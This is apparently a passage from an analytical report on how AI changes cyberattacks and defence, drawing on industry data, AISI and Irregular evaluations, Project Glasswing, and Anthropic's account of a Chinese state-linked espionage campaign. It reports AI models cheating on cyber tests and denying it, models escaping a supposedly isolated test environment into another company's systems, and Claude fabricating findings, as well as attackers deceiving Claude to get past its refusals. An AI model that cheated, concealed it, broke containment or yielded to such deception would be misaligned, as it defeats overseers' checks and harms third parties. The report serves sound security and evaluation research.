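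Whether this answers the objection depends on the kind of mistake. When a password fails, an agent can detect that at once and try something else. But a flaw in ransomware's encryption may go unnoticed until a victim recovers the files without paying, and an intruder may never learn which careless step alerted the defenders. AI seems to have given one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate a wider reach without making him more careful. He had an automated system for harvesting passwords but left his own server's address and the credentials for several of his accounts exposed.

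Better models will probably correct more of the hidden mistakes too. CrowdStrike expects that a model's output will need less human checking. That would help beginners most, since experts can already check it themselves.

### Telling the answers apart

Each answer predicts that the largest change will appear in a different place.

| If this is true | The largest change should be in |
|---|---|
| Small criminal outfits gain most | Successful break-ins by new or formerly minor groups |
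| The middle gains most | Attacks by established gangs and mid-ranking states, while beginners continue to fail |
| Skill no longer sets states apart | Break-ins at hardened targets by groups with no state behind them |
| States gain scale | The number of operations a known state group runs at once without hiring more people |

The available figures don't yet show whether AI narrows the gap. CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 than in 2024, but that number would rise if more groups adopted AI, even if none attacked more often. Punk Spider carried out 198 intrusions, an increase of 134%, while activity linked to China grew by 38%. This fits the idea that groups in the middle gain most. However, it compares the year's busiest ransomware group with all activity linked to China, and it doesn't separate the effect of AI from other changes.

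A fairer test would compare similar groups with and without AI. If Hultquist is right that every attacker now uses AI, no group without it is left to compare, and researchers will have to compare each group with its own earlier record. In a study of 832 banned accounts, Anthropic logged 13,873 actions and gave each attacker a risk score from 0 to 100. These data could supply part of the later record, but to measure uplift, researchers would also need to know who the attackers were and what they could do before they used AI. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) adds that specialists have no widely accepted way to evaluate AI's capabilities in cyberattacks or track how they change.

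Identifying the attacker may be the hardest part of testing whether AI has narrowed the gap in skill. Analysts have often taken skill as a sign that a state was involved. If a small gang used AI to break into a defence ministry, an analyst who relied on that sign would attribute the attack to a state, and so count the best evidence that the gap had closed as evidence against it. CSIS warns that AI also removes other clues, such as a programmer's habits or a foreigner's grammatical mistakes. Investigators would need to identify the gang by other means, such as arrests, ransom payments or a poorly hidden server.

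## The view that attacks stay familiar and defenders gain too

Many professional breach investigators think AI has changed the pace of attacks more than their nature. They still mostly find unpatched systems, stolen passwords and tricked employees. Sceptics add that defenders can use the same models as attackers and sometimes get access to them first.

### What investigators find

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, spent more than 500,000 hours investigating break-ins in 2025. In *M-Trends 2026*, the company's summary of that work, Kutscher (2026) writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI". He attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and organisational failures. Intruders got in with an exploit in 32% of Mandiant's cases and by deceiving somebody over the phone in 11%.

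The American telecoms company Verizon reviewed more than 31,000 incidents for its annual report on data breaches. Attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches, making flaws a more common entry point than stolen passwords for the first time, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). But Verizon thinks AI's main effect is still "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect", as quoted in Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says*. Verizon also studied 793 attackers whom Anthropic had penalised for misusing Claude. Fewer than 1% of them counted as high or critical risk, according to the blog jcmunera.

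Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), which draws on the security company's casework, describes the evidence for entirely new types of attack as "limited rather than absent". Even ransomware run by AI agents depends on old weaknesses. In eSecurity Planet's *How Agentic Ransomware is Changing Enterprise Cybersecurity*, the practitioner Parnes lists these as known flaws, badly managed passwords, services exposed to the internet and users with more access than they need.

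Such findings show how intruders got in, but not always whether AI helped them. A stolen password looks the same in the victim's records whether a person or a model wrote the email used to steal it. Verizon's data also cover only November 2024 to October 2025, as CPO Magazine points out, so they exclude all of 2026.

People still set the goals of these attacks and often have to check the results. The criminals linked to ShinyHunters let agents work out the details but decided what they wanted from the victim. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers had to check the model's output because some of it was false. Anthropic called this "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks", according to Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act*.

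Models also often fail to produce a working exploit. Xiao and colleagues gave six of Anthropic's models 18 recent Firefox security fixes and had the models try to exploit the flaws that had been fixed. Two models produced no exploits, two produced one each and Claude Opus 4.8 produced two. But Mythos Preview produced eight, so an attacker's chance of success depends heavily on which model they can use.

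### What criminals tell one another

Some of the sceptics' best evidence comes from criminals' own conversations. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) examines underground forum posts collected by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre and considers two possible futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", criminals sell software that does the work of a whole gang. In "vibercrime", coding assistants save people some time and may attract more beginners, but criminal businesses carry on much as before.

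The researchers identified 97,895 discussions related to AI from between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025, and analysed about 3,200 of them closely. They found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new flaw. Beginners gained little from coding assistants because they could already get ready-made scripts, and experienced users often mocked people who posted AI-written attack tools. People who could already program saved time on routine code, although they had to check it more carefully.

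Chatbots made for criminals also disappointed their users. The apparent developers of one withdrew it and admitted it was only an unrestricted ChatGPT. Safeguards on mainstream models seem to have helped. From late 2024, forum users complained that ways around them were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. AI made more difference to businesses that were already highly automated, such as spam websites, social-media bots and some romance scams.

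Hughes and colleagues later added discussions up to July 2026. Use of Claude had spread widely since January, mostly for the ordinary programming that any online business needs. People often announced that they had finished software with AI's help and then complained that they couldn't make money from it, so writing the code had evidently not been their main obstacle.

This is strong evidence against the idea that AI has quickly turned beginners into capable attackers. It is much weaker evidence about skilled groups, because the researchers did not study states or organised crime, and the most successful users may keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that people with a working method would have good reason to show it off. That is probably true of people who sell tools, but a gang that writes tools for its own use gains nothing by telling anyone.

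### The offence-defence balance

Scholars of international relations use the term "offence-defence balance" for whether conditions favour attacking or defending. If a new technology helps defenders more than attackers, attacking becomes less tempting. Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer networks and nine that defenders do, then considered how AI might alter each. He reached no overall verdict. The balance can refer to cost, damage or the likelihood of conflict, and AI may push these in different directions.

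One common argument is that an attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose each attempt has an independent one in 1,000 chance of success. After 100 attempts, the attacker has about a 10% chance of getting in. If AI lets her make 1,000 attempts, the chance rises to about 63%, and the defender must make each attempt ten times less likely to succeed to bring it back to 10%. However, more attempts also give defenders more chances to notice her and trace where the attacks come from.

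Defenders have the advantage of controlling the network. They can examine a gigabyte of their own software with the best model they can afford, whereas an intruder who ran a large model on the network or sent that much data out would risk detection. Defenders can also slow an intruder down, for instance by requiring a person to approve large file transfers. And AI could monitor the network at night for organisations that cannot afford night staff.

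But defenders also have to keep their systems working. A security update can do damage, as a faulty one from CrowdStrike did when it grounded airlines in 2024, so careful organisations test updates before installing them. They may also need several people's approval to buy a tool or wipe a machine. If AI speeds up the technical work but not these decisions, Lohn expects attackers to benefit more.

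Defenders can also make the same mistake in many places. When programmers copy a flawed example from a teaching website, they spread its flaw through many products. An AI model that learns from the same example may spread the flaw further if it writes a larger share of the world's code.

Whether defenders gain depends largely on how good the models become and who can use them. Lohn thinks that if expert-level AI were widely available, every organisation could defend itself as well as the best large companies do now. A small organisation might be harder to attack than a large one because it has fewer systems to protect. But specialists commonly believe that the best attackers can get into any system given enough time, and expert-level AI could give many more people that ability. Defenders would then have to hope that software contains a limited number of usable flaws and that they can find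 most of them before attackers do.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic began giving defenders early access to Mythos Preview, which it had decided not to release to the public. Its April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. It added about 150 organisations in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October it moved the members into a larger programme for vetted security professionals.

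The model soon found flaws that people had missed for years. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of May 22 reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical.

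The search for flaws in Firefox improved quickly. In March, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that an earlier Claude model had found 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then found and fixed 271 in a later version while testing Mythos Preview.

Repairs have been slower in open-source software, where the code is public and volunteers often do the maintenance. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the company's figures for reports and fixes in May, and Anthropic (2026) has since published newer ones.

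| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws with a known fix | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without a fix tripled. Some maintainers had only recently received the newest reports, and Anthropic may have missed some fixes. Some reports may also be wrong, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an independent check. Outside firms confirmed as real 94% of the model's findings that they checked.

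The people who check and repair flaws are now the bottleneck, and several maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes a wider shortage of repair capacity and notes that backlogs have forced some bug-reporting programmes to close. Companies can fix flaws faster when the code is their own. With a publicly available model, users of an Anthropic scanning product fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

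In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier complained that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic would not release details. He also rejected the claim that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. The Firefox results suggest that it is better than Anthropic's earlier models, but they don't compare it with other companies' models.

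Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public records in September. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 fixes, but its detailed list showed 202. Maintainers had fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Garrity still considers AI very useful for finding flaws, but his comparison suggests that counts of severe flaws based on Claude's own ratings are much too high.

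Nobody knows how many attacks the project has prevented. The number depends on whether attackers would have found the same flaws and whether users install the fixes.

### Fixes that nobody has installed

When a cloud company repairs a flaw on its own servers, it protects all its customers at once. But for a clinic that runs software on its own machines, publishing a fix may increase the danger until somebody installs it, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. This used to be slow, specialised work. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Mandiant in which 16 of 25 published flaws took a month or more to exploit.

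Mythos Preview built its first working Firefox exploit in just under an hour. An attacker who started when the fix appeared in Firefox's public code would have had the exploit about 18 days before Mozilla released the repaired browser. The test covered only one part of Firefox, but the result still matters because writing the exploit used to be the step of an attack that most needed rare expertise.

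The tests also cast doubt on the common practice of delaying fixes for flaws rated unlikely to be exploited. Microsoft had judged 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in the study less likely or unlikely to attract a working exploit. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14, although triggering a flaw is only a step towards exploiting it. A clinic's technician who postpones updates because of such ratings may now be taking a bigger risk than he realises.

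Installing fixes takes much longer than an hour. Microsoft's Autopatch service, which is faster than most arrangements, typically needs seven days to distribute an update to 90% of an organisation's enrolled machines. In Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), which covers about 13,000 organisations, the median time to completely fix a flaw that the US agency CISA lists as already under attack rose from 32 days to 43. The share of these flaws that organisations had completely fixed fell from 38% to 26%.

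These delays arose because organisations had more flaws to fix. AI was not the main cause, since the data end in October 2025. According to IT Brew's *By the numbers*, the median organisation had to fix 16 of the listed flaws in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. Security Point Break (2026) reports that organisations dealt with about 30% more flaws of all kinds than the year before, while the total, counting each affected machine or program separately, grew from 296 million to 527 million. If AI continues to find flaws faster than people can install fixes, the backlog will probably keep growing.

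Even an organisation that installed every fix immediately would sometimes be too late. In 2018, attackers began to exploit a flaw an average of 63 days after its fix came out. By 2025, the average was an estimated seven days before the fix, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. This average covers only the flaws that attackers used, and a few very early attacks can lower it a lot. It had already dropped to one day before the fix by 2024, so AI is unlikely to explain most of the change.

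Clinics often can't install fixes immediately. They may have to wait for a device's manufacturer to supply an update, or until staff can safely switch the device off. Xiao and colleagues expect medical devices and industrial control systems to become even more exposed as exploits get easier to develop. Project Glasswing helps the organizations that use these devices and systems only indirectly, through suppliers that use Mythos Preview to repair their products.

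Lohn thinks AI could help here too, by testing updates and working through the backlog. He suggests that defenders might gain more from extra speed than attackers, who are already fast. But someone at the clinic would have to choose the tool, give it control of the machines and take responsibility if an update disabled the appointment system. In the meantime, Anthropic recommends precautions that do not depend on any single fix, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping detailed records of network activity. The records are of little use to a school that has no one to read them, but it would still benefit from the login check.

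### Familiar attacks at greater speed

Verizon's point that defenders already know how to detect these techniques is reassuring mainly for organisations with a security team. Even for them, an attacker's speed can matter a great deal because, according to Parnes, many teams investigate during the time they assume attackers need between the stages of an attack.

A team that needed 40 minutes to investigate an alert and disconnect the machine would have stopped the average intruder in 2024 but not in 2025, according to CrowdStrike's figures for how quickly criminals spread through a network. Even if the intruders' methods stayed the same, their greater speed would have affected that team in much the same way as a new kind of attack.

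Attackers can also speed up without AI. In 2022, brokers typically took more than eight hours to pass a victim on to another group, and by 2025 the median was 22 seconds. Kutscher attributes this to brokers increasingly installing the second group's software during the original break-in. A faster attack therefore doesn't prove that AI was involved, but the victim has little time to respond either way.

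Defenders have become faster too. The median time before victims discovered an intruder fell from 146 days in 2015 to 14 days in 2025, according to SecurityWeek, although it was 10 days in 2023. Ransomware gangs may account for part of the decline, because they announce themselves. Mandiant's median for espionage cases in 2025 was 122 days. Many organisations keep their network records for only 90 days, so by the time they discover a spy they may no longer be able to tell how the spy got in.

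The obvious defence against a fast attack is software that automatically disconnects suspicious machines. Lohn warns that an attacker might trick a defensive agent into doing more harm than good. A hospital would have to choose between letting software disconnect its equipment without asking anyone and waiting for a person who might respond too late.

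## How much cost and skill AI removes in tests

The three views of AI-assisted attacks differ partly on how much of an intruder's labour and skill a model can replace. Incident reports rarely settle this, but researchers running laboratory tests can choose the target, count the attempts and record the cost.

Researchers use four kinds of test. They give models security puzzles, have them attack simulated company networks, ask them to find flaws in real products, or compare people who have AI with people who don't. Each test leaves out something that matters in a real attack.

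### Security puzzles

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a player breaks into a small system or decodes some data to find hidden text, the "flag". These puzzles suit AI testing because software can check the answer and each puzzle requires a particular skill, such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its original code).

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on nearly 100 puzzles in four grades, from ones for people with technical training but little knowledge of security to ones that usually require more than ten years' experience. On expert-level puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The older GPT-5.4 succeeded 52.4% of the time. GPT-5.5 solved one reverse-engineering puzzle in about ten minutes, while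 AISI thought a human expert might need 12 hours, according to Digital Today.

AISI also uses the puzzles to track progress. It rates each puzzle by the time a human expert would need to solve it, then estimates the length of puzzle a model can solve 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the figure for the best models was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Over a year, 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 at the faster one.

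Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but the puzzles are too short to show by how much. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, none takes longer than 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. The lengths are also uncertain, because AISI timed human experts on little more than a third of the puzzles and estimated the rest.

The research firm Lyptus ran a similar study with ten security professionals and found that the length of tasks models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder. The best models of early 2026 could handle tasks of about three hours. That is much longer than Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, partly because the models were newer and partly because Lyptus required only a 50% success rate.

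High scores don't always reflect hacking skill. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models AISI checked had cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Testers therefore need to check how a model reached its answer.

Anyone attempting a puzzle knows it has a solution, but an intruder on a company's network doesn't know which machines, if any, have a usable flaw.

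### Simulated company networks

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory used PACEbench, a set of 32 simulated targets, to test how much this uncertainty matters. In 17 targets, the model faces a single vulnerable machine. Most of the others add more machines, some without flaws, or require several break-ins in sequence. The best of the ten models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 59% on single machines, 37% on groups of machines and 13% on sequences. Models often got stuck investigating machines without flaws. None completed the longest attack, which required breaking into one part of a network and using it to reach another.

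The results for the last three targets, which sit behind firewalls, are inconsistent. Liu and colleagues write that no model got past a firewall, but they also score three models as having one success each on these targets. If those successes are errors, Sonnet 4.5's overall score falls from 0.335 to about 0.27.

These models all predate February 2026, and newer ones have done far better on long attacks. AISI's simulation The Last Ones has 32 steps across about 20 machines in four sections of a company network. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with access to the network, so the test covers what an intruder does after the initial break-in.

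In March 2026, Britain's NCSC reported that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated company attack. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that this was nearly six times as many steps as the best model managed eighteen months earlier, but that no public model had finished. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated company attack. AISI reports that a later version did so in six of ten attempts and completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten.

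Both simulations had weak defences. AISI then spent five months on a harder network called Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the security firm SpecterOps helped build the network and the NCSC reviewed its design. Zero Energy had stronger security controls, and AISI did not plant a route for the models to find. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run.

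| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly completed The Last Ones, according to The Decoder, so its failure suggests that Zero Energy is much harder. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row are unlikely to be luck, since they imply with 95% confidence that its true success rate on this network is at least about 78%. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its simulations before.

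But a mistake in AISI's set-up gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than intended, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). They had no passwords, but were in effect in the position of an intruder who already had a foothold. The result is therefore strong evidence about their ability to move through a well-protected network, but much weaker evidence about their ability to get into one. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

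### Flaws in real products

Testers design simulated networks, but the security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, has also had models attack current software and hardware in which nobody planted a flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 such challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
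| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did slightly better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Irregular's predictions of difficulty evidently don't match how hard the challenges are for models, which is also a reason to be cautious about AISI's task lengths.

GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days during the tests. One was in a widely used open-source database, and an attacker who could reach a vulnerable server could have used it to run commands and read the data. Another was in the part of a common browser that runs code from web pages. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox for that test. The sandbox normally keeps such code away from the rest of the computer, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past it. Irregular also counted the failures, which are needed to calculate a success rate.

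Models can also find mistakes in how people set up a system. AISI had several frontier models examine a cloud system, and every model found something worth fixing. They found a weakness that an intruder could exploit only by combining five steps. AISI's engineers could follow the steps but thought a routine review would probably have missed them.

These tests are the closest to real software, but they usually cover only one product. An attacker with a working exploit for a database still has to find an organisation that runs it, reach the server and do something profitable or useful there. Irregular tests more of this work in a separate set of ten long scenarios. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on them was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

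### People with and without AI

All these results come from models working alone. To measure uplift directly, researchers would randomly assign volunteers to two groups, give everyone the same target and the same ordinary tools, and let only one group use AI. The uplift would be the difference between the groups' success rates. Testing beginners and professionals separately would also show who gains most, on which Hultquist, CrowdStrike and Anthropic disagree.

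Such a trial needs a lot of volunteers. Suppose 20% of them succeed without AI and 40% succeed with it. Researchers would need about 80 volunteers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. By the time they had recruited and tested all 160, the model might be out of date.

None of the tests described above is a trial of this kind. Liu and colleagues use puzzles as a substitute, reasoning that each one requires a skill an attacker would need. But a puzzle score doesn't measure what a person gains from AI. An expert who would have solved the puzzle anyway saves only time, and a beginner may not know what to do with the answer.

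Similarly, contests between models and people don't measure how well people do with a model's help. Alias Robotics, which develops AI security tools, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79.1% in the forensics part of a 2026 cyber-defence exercise. A human team scored 80% after 72 hours of work. A model that does almost as well as a team could probably still save it a great deal of labour.

CSIS's *Who Pays?* cites Anthropic's report that large technology companies found zero-days five to ten times as fast with Mythos in their everyday defensive work. These companies employ experts and can read their own code, so an outside attacker might gain much less. They may also have put more people on the search once they had the model, which could explain part of the speedup.

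Trials with beginners matter less as models do more of the work themselves. GPT-6.2 Astra needed only a general goal to compromise Zero Energy, so a beginner who could start the same model on the same network should do about as well, which would be an enormous uplift. However, the beginner would first have to get the model without its safeguards and set up the software around it, as AISI's specialists did for the test. A trial with real beginners could show how many get stuck at that point.

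### What a successful attack costs

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* uses the term "attacker scarcity" for the shortage of experts that has protected neglected targets. It argues that researchers have focused too much on whether a model can carry out a whole attack, because a person can still direct the operation while a model does the steps that used to require a specialist. One of Irregular's tests, for example, requires a model to find a mathematical flaw in an unusual digital-signature system and use it to forge signatures. The paper makes an economic argument but gives no prices.

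A rough price can come from AISI's tests, as long as it includes the attempts that fail:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

Every GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy succeeded, at a median cost of $168. A human expert would need 20 hours for The Last Ones, an easier network. At the rate of $72 an hour that ITPro's *Why cyber attacks are getting quicker and costlier* uses for security staff, those hours would cost $1,440, more than eight times as much as the model's median run on Zero Energy.

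The model would fail more often on a less convenient target. If each attempt still cost $168, the average cost per success would rise as follows.

| Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|
| 100% | $168 |
| 50% | $336 |
| 20% | $840 |
| 10% | $1,680 |

The model costs less per success than an expert who never fails if it succeeds in more than about 12% of attempts. Experts also fail, and one who succeeded half the time would cost $2,880 per success.

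Failed runs can cost more than successful ones, because a stuck model may continue until its budget runs out. If half the runs succeeded at $168 and the other half failed at $500, each success would cost $668. The $168 also covers only computing, not the time a criminal would need to set up the agent, check its work and hide where the attack comes from. But an expert would probably need more than 20 hours for Zero Energy, so the true saving in labour could be larger.

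According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full run of The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. Neither model could finish the attack, so paying for more runs of either would not have produced a complete one.

GPT-6.2 Astra saves more labour than time. Its median of 15.4 hours is not much shorter than the expert's 20 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took more than twice as long as the expert. But one person can start a dozen runs at once and come back when they have finished. In the break-even model for neglected targets, the saved labour lowers the cost of breaking in but not the cost of collecting a ransom.

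### From test networks to real ones

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team monitoring it. In The Last Ones, a model could do things that would set off alarms in a real company without penalty. The cost formula depends on this because it treats each attempt as a fresh start, even if an earlier failure would have alerted defenders.

Tests that include some defence suggest that this matters. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that models triggered honeypots, which are decoys that defenders set up to expose intruders, and left other warning signs. The paper appeared in June, before the GPT-6 models, but Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra point the same way. Astra's success rate in finding and exploiting flaws was 100%, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its success rate in avoiding detection rose only from 51% to 52%. Models may therefore be getting better at breaking in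 without getting much better at staying hidden.

Alias Robotics reports that attackers' success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 55% when it added AI defenders to a test network. The company has a commercial interest in that result, and the range is wide, with more than half of attacks still succeeding at the upper end.

The Last Ones has no defenders, which makes it a more realistic test of attacks on targets like a small clinic with nobody watching its network. Its results probably apply best to the organisations least able to respond to an attack, and least well to a bank with specialists on duty all night.

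The objection that these tests use known or planted flaws is becoming weaker. PACEbench relies on flaws that were already public, and The Last Ones contains a deliberate route through the network, but Zero Energy and Irregular's product tests have neither limitation. Woodward and Rogoyski wrote in 2026 that AI "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound". Zero Energy followed many good security practices and the models still got through it, but they had an accidental head start, so the result doesn't settle whether AI can gain initial access to a well-secured system.

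Specialists also disagree about what counts as a hardened target. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them "across many well-protected systems" without step-by-step guidance. AISI considers its own results consistent with OpenAI's rating. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. OpenAI and Irregular can both be right if many well-protected systems lack the best available protection.

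A test's budget can bias its results in either direction. AISI limits the computing used on its puzzles so that it can compare models over time, which makes the newest ones look weaker than they are. AISI and Irregular found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models and found that progress rose with the logarithm of the computing they used, with no sign of levelling off. On that pattern, raising the budget from $85 to $850, which a state could easily afford, would gain an attacker about as many extra steps as raising it from $8.50 to $85.

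In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. A single accident is not enough to estimate a success rate, but it shows that models can do some of this work against a real company that had not agreed to be a target.

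AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. According to Thesis9, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and gives broader access only to security users it has approved, so an ordinary customer can't simply repeat the test on someone else's network. How long that protection lasts depends partly on when somebody publishes an equally capable model that anyone can download.

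### How far open-weight models trail

AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyber ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well on the puzzles as the best models released four months earlier. On simulated networks it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it is based on few simulations.

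That month AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested Kimi K3. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, had announced it would release the model's weights by July 27. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be from below 1% to about 45%.

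The institutes also asked the models to build exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, with partial credit for intermediate steps. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code they choose, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

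The lag therefore depends on the task. An open-weight developer needed only about three months to match Mythos Preview's first completion of The Last Ones, if one success in ten counts as matching it. But Kimi K3 was still well behind at building the most serious browser exploits.

If the gap stays at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November 2026, would appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027. AISI warns that it can't predict from its estimate whether open-weight developers will repeat the recent jumps in ability. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so most people would have to rent powerful computers to run it. But a well-funded group could run it privately, and once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies.

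Restricting access to the best models can delay attackers, probably for months rather than years. That is longer than the 43 days the median organisation in Verizon's data took to completely fix a flaw that attackers were already exploiting. But it may be far too short for a hospital that has to replace a scanner its manufacturer no longer updates.

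## What state-linked groups have done with AI

Most of the public evidence about how state-linked groups use AI comes from the companies that develop it. Google and Anthropic can see what people ask their models to do, and their investigators try to match suspicious accounts with known hacking groups. But the companies can't see what these groups do with competitors' models or with models running on the groups' own computers.

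At first, attackers mainly used AI to save time. During 2025, they began to deploy malware that itself uses AI, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). That November, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a much more ambitious operation, in which a model did most of the spies' hands-on work.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

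Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins.

The attackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's Claude models write and run software. They built a framework around it that divided each attack into small jobs, gave these to several copies of the model and kept track of the results. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with cyberattacks, so the attackers lied to it about what the work was for.

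A person began each attack by naming a target. Claude surveyed the target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote an exploit and tested it. It then wrote up its findings, and a person decided whether to break in. People also had to approve two later steps: using stolen passwords to go further into a network, and the final choice of data to take. Claude did most of the work between these decisions. In one successful break-in, it mapped the victim's internal network and identified the most valuable systems by itself.

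Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the operation's speed, number of requests and pattern of activity. At the busiest times, Claude carried out several operations a second, which no person could do.

| Part of the attack | Claude's time | Operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Copying and sorting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

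An operator who spent ten minutes on a break-in that took Claude four hours could in theory supervise 24 break-ins at once. The actual number was probably lower, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check everything. Failed logins may also have delayed the group and made it easier to detect.

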